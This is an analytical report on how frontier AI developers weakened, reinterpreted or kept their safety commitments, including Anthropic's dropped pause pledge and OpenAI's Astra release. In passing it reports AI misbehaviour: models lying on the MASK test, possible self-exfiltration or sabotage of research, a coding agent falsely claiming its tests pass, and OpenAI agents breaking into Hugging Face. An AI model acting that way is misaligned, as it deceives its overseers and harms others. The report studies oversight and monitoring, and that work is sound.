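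The ambiguity is also a better reason to doubt that the thresholds would prompt other people to act than to drop the thresholds. Version 2.0 had already put the burden of proof on Anthropic, so an unclear result counted in favour of more safeguards, as it did in May 2025. The rule became a problem when Anthropic didn't think it could build the next safeguards in time.

### Karnofsky's account from inside

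Karnofsky joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on the RSP and began pushing for a rewrite the following month. He argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the old policy worked well when its goals were ambitious but achievable. His best example is the protection against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Building it required people in many departments to accept extra work and unhappy customers, and Karnofsky doubts that Anthropic would have reached the same standard without a public goal. He is less sure that the result was worth the effort.

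Preparing for ASL-4 was very different. Karnofsky writes that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability of crossing two of the higher thresholds, AI R&D-5 and CBRN-4, within two years. CBRN-4 concerned substantial help to the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. People generally understood both thresholds to require protection against state-backed attackers. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build this protection in time without a pause, perhaps of several years, or restrictions that would amount to one. Staff could try long shots that would probably waste resources, or improve security gradually and hope that the requirements would not apply soon.

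He felt this distorted the company's judgement of its own models. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of these lines, the policy would require a pause that could be extremely damaging to the company and, in his view, would bring little public benefit. He describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities and that safeguards were on track, but he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable judgements.

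This is first-hand evidence that a trigger with burdensome consequences can bias the people who decide whether it has fired. Karnofsky uses it to argue for the revision he led, so he had a reason to emphasise the pressure, but the admission is also unflattering to his employer. His solution was to remove the consequence, which should make honest answers easier to give but also means Anthropic has to do much less when it gives one.

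Anthropic could instead have let outsiders do the measuring. Karnofsky favours outside review and hoped to make it routine quickly, but he was wary of promising it. A reviewer who saw confidential material and judged it unreasonably would have great credibility, and the company could not easily reply without revealing secrets. Suitable reviewers were also scarce because many Anthropic employees have social ties to AI safety organisations or might donate to them. Version 3.0 therefore requires a full outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has redacted so much of the public version that readers can't properly assess its conclusions.

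Karnofsky also considered keeping the old policy until the last moment, in case the ambitious safeguards worked out. He rejected this because the distortions were affecting work every day and staff could not follow two incompatible plans. He also thought that the last moment might come soon, and that dropping the commitment then would encourage a race to the bottom more than a principled revision in advance would. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic broke its promises but agrees about the timing. He writes that officially breaking a commitment early is more honest than breaking it silently later or changing the policy just before a release.

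If Anthropic had waited and then used its escape clause, the old rules would have required it to acknowledge the danger from its own systems while it was lowering its safeguards. It conveniently avoided this by revising the rules first. Karnofsky may be right that such a statement would have alarmed nobody, but no developer has tried making one.

### What staff had told outsiders

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, believed the old policy was a promise because, he writes in comments on Karnofsky's post, Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound them to the mast. He had been complaining that Anthropic had gone back on an earlier understanding that it would not advance AI capabilities. Staff disputed that it had ever promised this and said the RSP, by contrast, was an explicit commitment he should hold the company to.

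Employees also told Habryka that Anthropic was aiming for security against state-backed hackers and was ready to pause if it failed. He repeatedly answered that such security was unachievable and that Anthropic would change the requirement before it had to meet it. Many dismissed this and advised him to defer to the company's security chief, but his prediction was essentially correct.

The most disputed evidence is an exchange between a critic and Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic. The critic complained that the RSP did not make clear under what conditions the company "would actually pause". Hubinger replied that the conditions were very clear and that the critic could not have read the policy. He also pointed to a commitment to work out, by the time Anthropic reached ASL-3, the conditions that would halt scaling beyond it. Anthropic dropped the general form of that commitment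 in March 2025, two months before it activated ASL-3, although the same update added new thresholds at higher levels.

After version 3.0 appeared, Hubinger said people were misreading him. He said he had explained what limits the policy set, not claimed that Anthropic would never change them. He added that his case for such policies had always depended on their becoming regulation, and that people should put less faith in them now that this looked extremely unlikely. Habryka compared the situation to a website operator assuring a worried user that the privacy policy forbids sharing private messages, then changing the policy a week later and sharing them.

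Hubinger's reading of what he wrote is defensible. But someone who asks when a company would actually pause wants to know what the company will do, and that turned out to depend most on whether its leaders still thought pausing was a good idea.

Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, agrees with Hubinger about this exchange but with Habryka about the wider pattern. In replies that Mowshowitz quotes, Thomas writes that much of the first version, and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024, presented the commitments as far more ironclad than they were. He calls this poor judgement and includes himself among those at fault. He also reports that a version of the new approach was widely accessible to staff as early as January 2025, more than a year before the public heard of it.

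People acted on what they had heard about the commitments. Habryka recalls arguing that China would steal the weights of any very powerful American model, and others answering that Anthropic had committed to preventing this. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI policy researcher, accused Anthropic and its staff of using the commitments to dismiss critics, recruit people worried about safety and argue for voluntary measures when governments were more open to strict regulation. Thomas accepted that the RSP had played some role in recruitment but disputed the point about regulation, saying the aim had been to show that such rules worked and so make them easier to put into law. Karnofsky was surprised by how few specific examples people gave of who had promised what and who had relied on it.

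Hardly any of these critics wanted Anthropic to pause merely because it had once promised to. Habryka thinks the company should stop scaling and campaign for a general pause, but he thinks the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it. Mowshowitz thanks Anthropic for its honesty. Both argue that a company that breaks a promise for good reasons should still face consequences for having made it. They also argue that Anthropic's new commitments deserve less trust, and Mowshowitz would prefer the company to call them intentions.

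### GovAI's mixed verdict

Williams and Freund's view of version 3.0 was rather negative at first but became more positive as they studied it. They expected that Anthropic would be more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks without the pause commitment. Breaking the promise would have attracted scrutiny, and keeping it would have been a credible warning. A published report that admits high risk while defending a release will not have the same effect. But they had already thought a pause unlikely, and the escape clause had always made the promise conditional.

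In their analysis, Anthropic had three options. It could keep the commitment, pause, and fall behind. It could keep the commitment and later invoke the escape clause, which would tempt it to understate its own contribution to the risk. Or it could openly drop the commitment and offer something else. They preferred the third option because they thought honesty about constraints was better than a commitment nobody would follow.

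This argument is persuasive if the choice was between the whole commitment and none of it. Anthropic might instead have kept a promise to pause if it lacked safeguards that it was able to build, or made its escape clause harder to invoke. Williams and Freund suggest that it could have made more unconditional commitments, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it deploys models above a certain capability. They also argue that a company that blames a collective action problem should campaign harder for regulation, and that Anthropic has done less than its own reasoning calls for. Their greatest worry about other developers is that those companies will copy the weaker commitments but not the new reporting.

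### Reneging, withdrawal or correction

When Anthropic dropped the commitment, it had not declared that any model had crossed a threshold requiring a pause. It was finding it hard to rule out AI R&D-4, which called for an affirmative case. A pause was more likely to follow from CBRN-4 or AI R&D-5, which the company's leaders thought it might reach within two years.

Anthropic did not break the letter of its policy, which it was free to revise. Its board approved the change, and it published the new text with an explanation. The first version had apparently set a higher bar for changing commitments than Anthropic eventually applied, but later versions had replaced it. However, the company had led others to believe the commitment was binding. Its employees described it as a binding promise, Karnofsky and Thomas both acknowledge the false impression, and the company did little to correct that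 impression until it no longer wanted the commitment.

"Withdrawal" is therefore the most accurate word for what Anthropic did. It dropped the pause commitment before the trigger fired because it expected the trigger to fire and did not intend to comply. Anyone who counts two years as "about to fire" could reasonably call this reneging. The early timing is some evidence of sincerity, since Karnofsky was arguing for the change a year before it happened, when no pause was imminent. But Anthropic replaced a duty to stop with a duty to report, which is considerably less burdensome.

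The treatment of AI R&D-4 is harder to defend. By Anthropic's own account, a model was close enough to the threshold that ruling out that it had crossed it had become a matter of subjective judgement. Within two weeks, the company had removed both the threshold and the duty attached to it, which amounts to changing a commitment as its trigger comes near. This is a mild instance, because Anthropic was already publishing reports that covered much of the same ground and could probably have written an affirmative case with little extra work, but that also makes it harder to see why the company needed to remove the duty.

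"Honest correction" fits how Anthropic announced the change better than it fits the change itself. The company was open about what it was giving up, and some of that had been a mistake to promise. But it had also benefited from the promise for more than two years before changing it.

### The Roadmap, the Risk Reports and METR's reviews

Version 3.0 introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic grades its own progress and may change the goals, but says it will try not to lower them just because it has missed them. Karnofsky hopes that embarrassment and poor performance reviews will motivate staff almost as well as the threat of a pause did. He compares the goals to a runner's personal best, which can motivate more than the world record. By 2 April 2026 Anthropic had met two of the goals by launching research projects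 on unusually strong security and completing an internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards.

Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months on its deployed models, including internal-only models that pose significantly greater risks. It obtained outside reviews before the policy required any. In March, METR (2026) reviewed the sabotage report on Opus 4.6, and in May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in the first Risk Report. Both times, METR assessed the original text and then Anthropic's planned changes to it. In April, version 3.2 of the policy allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request further outside reviews and approve the reviewer. Version 3.4 narrowed the requirement to share reports with staff, so that fully unredacted reports must now go to at least 200 employees instead of everyone with regular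 clearance.

Anthropic published its second Risk Report in August 2026. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a cybersecurity blog, notes that Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters meant to block help with chemical and biological weapons. These filters are part of the ASL-3 safeguards it had promised to maintain. The disclosure shows that the reports can reveal unwelcome facts, and that a company can unknowingly break a commitment that is still in its policy.

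Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) defends the "low" rating with a chain of claims, including that its models probably have no strong hidden capabilities and are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic has failed to notice. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October 2026. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

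The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Letting an outsider publish such criticism goes further than self-assessment. However, if the risk is low because the models are limited, it will rise as they improve, and Anthropic made its promise to pause for that situation.

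METR then examined automated research with much greater access. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic had rewritten its AI research threshold on 8 July and explained the change in its changelog. The models might not have crossed the threshold under the earlier wording.

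Readers cannot easily settle the question themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. Under version 3.4, if the models were found to have crossed the AI research threshold, any heavily redacted Risk Report would need a full outside review, but Anthropic would have to pause only if it also had clear evidence about its competitors.

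## Changed rules and disputed readings across AI developers

Anthropic publicly dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally and explained why at length. Other developers have also loosened their frameworks, usually with much less explanation. Critics accuse OpenAI, xAI and Google of breaking their own rules when releasing models.

### How firm the promises to halt were

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve developers' frameworks from 0 to 100 percent on each of 65 criteria. They did the work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates how AI companies manage risk, and took the criteria from standards for AI and for industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Two researchers did the first scoring and two others checked it. Firm wording such as "we will" received higher scores than "we may consider".

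Anthropic came first with 34 percent, just ahead of OpenAI with 33, and Cohere came last with 8. The median was 18. The scores are low partly because they measure developers against a standard that older industries took decades to reach. However, a developer that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so most companies could have promised far more without inventing new provisions.

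One criterion was whether the developer had a clear policy of stopping development if it could not put the required safeguards in place. Eight of the twelve developers scored 25 percent or less, and the other four scored 50 percent. METR had counted eight frameworks with conditions for halting development, so a developer can evidently include such a condition without committing to much.

| Developer | Promise | Weakness |
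|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | To "halt further development" at its Critical capability level | Does not cover withdrawing models already in use |
| Anthropic (version 2.2) | To pause training of more capable models | Uses weaker language about deployment |
| Meta | To stop development if mitigations fail | Applies only if the model would "uniquely enable" a threat |
| xAI | That it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system | Leaves the choice to xAI, and only for "material and unjustifiable" risks |

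By April 2026, Anthropic and Meta had both replaced these promises with weaker ones.

Ten of the twelve developers scored at least 50 percent for explaining how they decide whether to go ahead with a model. They were much vaguer about what should make them refuse to go ahead. None set a measurable standard for safeguards on a released model, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreak attempts. A developer that firmly promises to stop if its safeguards are inadequate can therefore still argue that they are adequate.

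Stelling and colleagues took the documents at face value, so a careless company with a good document would outscore a careful one that publishes little. They also disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third.

Six companies are listed as having promised at the Seoul summit to publish a framework and not done so: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. This is the clearest open breach among the cases here, because nobody disputes what the promise required or whether the frameworks exist. It has attracted less attention than the arguments over companies that did publish.

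### The pause pledges, company by company

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had "weakened or voided" their pledges to pause unilaterally. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June. Seven outside experts then graded the companies without using fixed weights for the evidence. Anthropic received a B− for its safety framework, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C− and xAI a D.

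Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that its panel includes several prominent researchers who share its concerns. The article also reports that the whole panel thought these changes undermined safety frameworks across the industry, but in the detailed findings only one reviewer says this, and only about Anthropic's retreat.

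Readers can judge the changes for themselves, because the institute's grading sheets quote or describe the old and new wording.

| Developer | Earlier rule | Later rule |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "Only models with a post-mitigation score of 'medium' or below can be deployed" | Halt development at Critical until safeguards meet a Critical standard, with a clause allowing changes in response to rivals (April 2025) |
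| Google DeepMind | "we would put on hold further deployment or development" (version 1.0) | A response plan "may involve" putting either on hold (version 2.0), then no commitment to pause (versions 3.0 and 3.1) |
| Meta | "Stop" at Critical and "Do not release" at High | "Develop with Mitigations" at Critical and "Deploy with mitigations" at High (April 2026) |

Meta's new labels might lead to the same decisions as the old ones if Meta always found adequate mitigations. But the old framework required Meta to stop if it found none, and the new one has no equivalent requirement. The new framework also adds loss of control as a risk category and commits Meta to a public report on the testing and safeguards of each frontier release.

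Google DeepMind weakened its pledge about development in two steps, first making the pause optional and then removing it. The second step is closer to withdrawal than to goalpost-moving. Version 3.1, from April 2026, still allows external deployment "only after" an internal body judges the remaining risk acceptable. If the model has reached one of Google's critical capability levels, that body also needs a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough.

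The evidence against OpenAI is weaker. Its old rule concerned deployment and its new one explicitly requires a halt in development, so the two quotations don't show that it abandoned a pause. The old rule already depended on OpenAI's own assessment of its safeguards. The reviewer who accused OpenAI of backsliding cited the new clause about rivals, which is better evidence.

Calling any of these changes goalpost-moving also requires knowing how close the developer's models were to the relevant threshold, which a comparison of texts can't show. For Meta, there is too little evidence to tell. OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025 and announced later that year that GPT-5 had reached its High level, so its models were probably fairly close to the threshold when it made the revision.

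### Smaller changes at Google DeepMind and xAI

Stelling and colleagues also compared successive versions of the Google DeepMind and xAI frameworks, the two that changed during their study. They found several reductions in precision that neither company had clearly justified.

Version 2.0 of Google's Frontier Safety Framework defined one threshold for automated AI research as substantially accelerating progress, "e.g. 2x", from 2020 to 2024 rates. Version 3.0, published in September 2025, drops the example and refers only to "historical rates". If AI doubled the pace of Google's research, outsiders could have cited the old text to say the threshold had been met, but now they would first have to argue about what counts as substantial. Google also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function", and allowed itself to consider how much risk a model adds compared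 with competitors' models.

Vaguer wording makes it easier for a developer to deny that it has exceeded a standard, whereas a developer that exceeds a published number has to explain itself. Google made other parts of its framework stricter, however. The current version covers harmful manipulation and some internal uses of models, and has alert thresholds that give warning before a model reaches a critical level.

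xAI published a draft framework in February 2025 and a final one in August. The draft committed it to having outsiders test its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement immediately in some situations. In the final version, xAI "may" give outside testers unredacted documents and "may" notify the authorities.

The draft also contained specific capability thresholds, which the final version removed. In July, between the two versions, xAI released Grok 4, which scored above the draft's thresholds on cybersecurity tests. This is the clearest case in the two comparative studies of a developer changing a rule after its model triggered it, since xAI removed the threshold a month after the model passed it. xAI's best defence is that the document was only a draft, so others had less reason to rely on it than on a finished policy. xAI also released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual report on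 a model's tests, although it had said it would share such results. If the draft counts as a commitment, xAI openly breached it by withholding the model card.

The two studies differ slightly over what xAI still promises. The Future of Life Institute writes that xAI "commits" to fully shutting down a system until xAI has a more targeted response. Stelling and colleagues quote wording that has "may" before the shutdown, so it is better to treat the shutdown as optional.

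Many frameworks changed in the same direction, and the usual explanation is competition. In 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that companies would easily discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate commitments that reduced returns. New laws may also have contributed. California can now fine a large developer for violating its own framework, which gives the company's lawyers a reason to prefer "may" to "will". A developer could soften its text for that reason without changing what it does, and an outsider could not tell from the edit alone whether its practices had changed.

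### OpenAI's clause about rivals

Under its April 2025 framework, OpenAI may adjust its requirements "if another frontier AI developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, OpenAI may do so only if the overall risk of severe harm does not increase, it publicly acknowledges the change, and its safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's, a claim it must support with reasons.

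This is an escape clause, so OpenAI would not be reneging if it used the clause on these terms. The terms are easier to meet than those METR proposed in 2023, since OpenAI does not have to press for regulation or admit that its own work has become unsafe.

The condition about overall risk is the most important, and how strict it is depends on what one assumes about attackers. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99 percent of attempts to get help with a weapon, and a rival releases an equally capable model whose safeguards stop 60 percent. OpenAI could weaken its safeguards until they stop 65 percent and still be more protective than the rival.

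If an attacker tries each model once, and the attempts are independent, the chance of getting help from at least one rises from about 41 percent to 61 percent, so the condition would forbid the change. But if the attacker can keep trying the rival's model until an attempt succeeds, OpenAI's safeguards make almost no difference and the condition would permit the change. OpenAI decides which assumption is more realistic. Its leadership can reject the advice of its internal safety group, although a committee of the board can reverse the leadership's decision.

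Stelling and colleagues warn that relative standards like this could lower safety across the industry, because each company that weakens its safeguards also lowers the baseline for the others. The requirement to stay more protective than the rival slows this process but doesn't prevent it. In the example, OpenAI would end up only five percentage points above a competitor it had considered reckless.

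There is also a reasonable case for the clause. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has noted that fixed thresholds can put a careful developer at a disadvantage when competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards. If the extra safeguards then protect nobody, the developer has accepted that disadvantage for no benefit. A stated exception that the developer must announce when it uses it is also better than a quiet reinterpretation. But OpenAI did not rely on this exception when critics accused it of breaking its framework in February 2026.

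### GPT-5.3-Codex and the missing safeguards

The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks when AI companies change or violate their safety policies, has challenged releases by OpenAI, xAI and Google. Gallagher sets out the group's case and the companies' replies in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Because Gallagher argues for outside standards and independent checks, this account is worth comparing with the wording of the frameworks.

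In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it classified as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI's rule, as the Future of Life Institute quotes it, requires a model with this rating to have "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment (Appendix C.2) for large-scale internal deployment". The concern is that a model with strong hacking skills and goals of its own could copy itself out of the company or sabotage OpenAI's research.

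According to Gallagher, OpenAI announced in the introduction to its safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards. On page 29, it acknowledged that the measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard, but called the framework's wording "ambiguous". It said it had meant the requirement to apply only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently on long tasks. It also said it had no robust way to test for this ability. Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, both concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

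The quoted rule supports them, since the only capability it mentions is cybersecurity, but OpenAI's reading fits the rule's purpose. In its reply to the institute's survey, the company said that strong hacking skills remove one obstacle to a model escaping or sabotaging research, and that the model might succeed if it also had abilities such as long-range autonomy. However well a model can hack, it is less dangerous inside a company if it loses track of its plan after ten minutes.

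But OpenAI's framework lists long-range autonomy as a subject for research and gives it no threshold. On OpenAI's reading, the duty depended on this second capability, which had no robust test either, so nobody could have shown that the trigger had fired. If OpenAI had always meant to require both capabilities, it could have corrected the text before using the model widely.

This was therefore a reinterpretation with little support in the text. It is harder to tell whether OpenAI's safeguards were inadequate in practice. The appendix lists examples of suitable measures, including an AI monitor, human approval of actions and logs that a model cannot edit, but sets no standard for judging whether they are adequate. OpenAI has described a similar AI monitor, which reviews the full conversations and reasoning of its internal coding agents. Because the rule applies to internal use, any breach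 may have begun before the public release, when outsiders could not see it.

### xAI's limit on lying

xAI made its August 2025 framework unusually easy to check by including a number. According to Gallagher, it could not deploy a model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on MASK, a test of whether models knowingly make false statements under pressure. One week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 percent. The company said that the limit did not apply because it had designed the model for coding.

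The Future of Life Institute's grading sheets confirm that xAI had set a numerical threshold for loss of control, but they also quote xAI's argument, which Gallagher omits, that the benefits of deploying a model "may outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark". The limit was therefore less absolute than Gallagher suggests. xAI could have argued that the coding model's benefits justified an exception, but its reported defence was that the limit did not cover the model.

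That defence has some merit. MASK mostly tests a model's statements in conversation, and programmers may care more about whether its code runs. Gallagher answers that the risk of losing control is arguably greater when a model acts on its own, as coding agents do. An agent that falsely reports that its code passed every test is also a danger to the people who rely on it.

The timing counts heavily against xAI. It had published the limit a week earlier, when it presumably knew it was about to release a coding model, so it could easily have written an exemption. It cannot have learned much about the test in seven days. This was formally a reinterpretation, because xAI left the limit in place and said it did not apply, but the text gives that reading so little support that it comes very close to an open breach.

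A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 percent. (Gallagher calls this an honesty rate, but it makes sense only as a dishonesty rate.) Perhaps xAI made the model more honest because of the limit, which would be a small success for the framework. However, a score so close to the limit is weak evidence that the model's true rate was below it. If the test had 1,000 independent questions, chance alone would typically move the score by about 1.6 percentage points, so a second run could easily have scored above 50 percent.

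### Gemini 3 Deep Think and the duty to test again

On 12 February 2026, Google released an updated Deep Think, Gemini 3's mode for difficult reasoning. It scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 percent. Google's framework required new evaluations when an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

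Gallagher reports that the Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When questioned further, the spokesperson added that Google had also run extra safety tests, which had shown the launch was safe. The following week, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro from the start, and that the public had used the new model for seven days while Google cited tests of its predecessor.

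Google's first answer was weak, even if it was accurate. The duty depended on what the updated system could do, and a rise in score from 31 to 85 percent looks like a material increase in performance whichever model produced it. Google's second answer was stronger because the duty was to carry out evaluations, not necessarily to publish them. Stelling and colleagues found that Google's framework did not commit it to publishing evaluation results.

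The record doesn't contain enough information to classify this case. If Google ran adequate tests before the launch, it kept its obligation but gave a misleading first reply. If it ran none because it regarded the update as the same model, it reinterpreted the rule. If it recognised that it had to test but launched first, it committed an open breach. Dated test results would settle the matter, and an outside reviewer with access to them could too.

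Two months after the launch, Google adopted version 3.1 of its framework, which the Future of Life Institute says requires a new assessment when improvements could materially undermine the reasons for accepting the risk. The earlier rule, as Gallagher quotes it, does not include that condition. If Google added the condition in April, it narrowed its duty to reassess soon after a dispute about that duty. The change could be a way to weaken an inconvenient rule, or a sensible way to avoid repeating every test after a harmless improvement.

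### Pausing only if everyone pauses

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed, within days of each other, having the option to slow or pause frontier development. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, also said he would support a pause. No company committed to pausing first, and according to the Future of Life Institute's description of these statements, a pause would begin only if several well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, agreed to stop at the same time on identical, verifiable terms.

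The statements also left open what danger would trigger a pause, what would end it, and who would decide either question. These gaps could lead to the same kinds of dispute that followed the releases by OpenAI, xAI and Google, but with several companies and governments interpreting the terms at once.

The condition is sensible, since a developer that pauses alone achieves little if its competitors carry on. But it also means that endorsing a pause commits a developer to very little, because one company or country that refuses to join releases all the others. A developer that privately believes an agreement between the United States and China is impossible can endorse a pause without expecting to take part in one.

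A company's efforts to bring about an agreement are better evidence of whether it wants one. It could draft the missing terms, open its data centres to inspectors or support legislation that would bind it along with its competitors. Later in 2026, OpenAI held back some of its own work after its agents attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic delayed its next model. Neither company waited for rivals to do the same, although its endorsement of a joint pause had not required it to act alone.

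## What AI developers did when they declared a threshold crossed

Most disputes so far concern rules that a developer changed, or read narrowly, before it agreed that any trigger had fired. The two clearest exceptions are Anthropic in May 2025, over help with weapons, and OpenAI in August and September 2026, over hacking. Each company announced that its model had crossed a demanding threshold, or that it could not rule this out, and put major safeguards in place before releasing the model. This counts against a simple prediction that developers renege once a promise becomes burdensome. But each company ended up with a lighter obligation than an outsider would have expected from its policy.

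### Anthropic and ASL-3

On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and activated its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time. Its policy required them for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but said it could no longer rule this out, as it had with earlier models. Its policy therefore required it to act as if the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic applied the safeguards even though the inconclusive tests would have given a reluctant company an easy excuse not to.

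ASL-3 set requirements for deployment and security. The deployment safeguards had to withstand persistent attempts to get help with weapons. Anthropic relied mainly on classifiers that screen users' requests and the model's answers, and it paid outsiders to look for jailbreaks. For security, Anthropic had to protect the model's weights against most attackers, such as criminal gangs, though not against states that singled it out. It reported more than 100 security controls. One required two people to authorise access to the weights. Another limited how fast data could leave the company's systems, so that copying the very large weight files would take long enough for staff to notice.

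Anthropic did not report the total burden of these protections. A research version of the classifiers that it had described a few months earlier increased the computing needed to run a model by 23.7 percent and refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. Karnofsky described extra work and unhappy customers from the same kind of safeguard. Anthropic released Opus 4 and its protections on the same day, so outsiders could not tell whether preparing the protections had delayed the model.

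Eight days before the launch, Anthropic had issued version 2.2 of its policy, which narrowed the security standard. The standard had covered theft by employees, but the new version excluded "sophisticated insiders", a term that included employees who had, or could request, access to systems that process the weights. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, drew attention to the change and noted that outsiders could not tell how many employees the exclusion covered.

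There is a practical case for the exemption, because somebody has to work on the systems that run the model, and it is very hard to stop a skilled engineer from abusing that access. But Anthropic presumably knew this when it wrote the standard, and it changed the text only when it was about to be bound by it. Under the old text, it would have had to either show that it could stop such insiders, delay the model, or release it in breach of the standard. Anthropic weakened only this requirement. It kept the others, even though the evidence of danger was weaker than a determined sceptic would have demanded. Nine months later it dropped its broader promise to pause.

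### What OpenAI had promised

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two capability levels. A model reaches High if it significantly increases the risk from existing routes to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It reaches Critical if it opens a new kind of route to severe harm with no ready precedent. A High model needs adequate safeguards before deployment and appropriate security during development. A Critical model also needs safeguards against severe harm during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

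In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- with suitable tools but no human help, it can find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's makers) of every severity in many well-defended critical systems;
- given only a broad goal, it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets.

At the Critical level, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard". Read literally, this requirement lets OpenAI resume development once it has written down what adequate safeguards would be, even if it has not built them. Another provision closes most of this gap by requiring safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks while development continues. OpenAI's leadership decides whether the safeguards are sufficient, on the advice of an internal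 Safety Advisory Group.

OpenAI's framework is less clear about inconclusive tests. If Anthropic could not show that a model was below a threshold, its 2025 policy was to treat the model as having crossed it. OpenAI's framework has no such rule. If a model "appears likely to cross" a threshold, OpenAI must start work on safeguards without waiting for a formal decision. It must use "extreme caution" with a model that it forecasts will reach Critical, but it has to halt only once a model has reached that level. OpenAI also wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached Critical.

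### From "cannot rule out" to release

On 6 August 2026, after a few days of testing, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company isolated its test environments, encrypted and locked down the model's weights, and began monitoring everything Astra did as an agent. It also paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new security controls. Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that OpenAI had voluntarily told the White House it planned to delay the release. Constantin wrote in *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* (2026) that this might be the first time a leading lab had slowed down because of what its own AI could do.

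OpenAI was already slowing some of its training for a different reason. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, it stopped its research models from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then checked each type of work before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reported this pause and said that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Many Astra workloads were also waiting to move to more secure systems. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller-scale training continued.

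The same post announced that OpenAI would "evolve" its framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) called this a rewrite of a document that mostly dated from 2023, although OpenAI had reworked the framework's categories and levels in April 2025. As recently as 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) had described the framework as the foundation of how it managed its most serious risks.

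On 28 August, OpenAI restarted the large run. Four days later, it declared in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first model to reach Critical and that the safeguards were good enough for release. It released the model on 3 September.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | What the April 2025 text required |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Said it could not rule out Critical, and paused Astra work that did not meet new controls | Work on safeguards and "extreme caution" for a model likely to reach Critical |
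| 18 August | Reported a two-week training pause, kept its largest run on hold and announced a revision of the framework | The same (OpenAI had expected to finish any update before a model reached Critical) |
| 28 August | Restarted the largest run under new security rules | Adequate safeguards during development, if the model was Critical |
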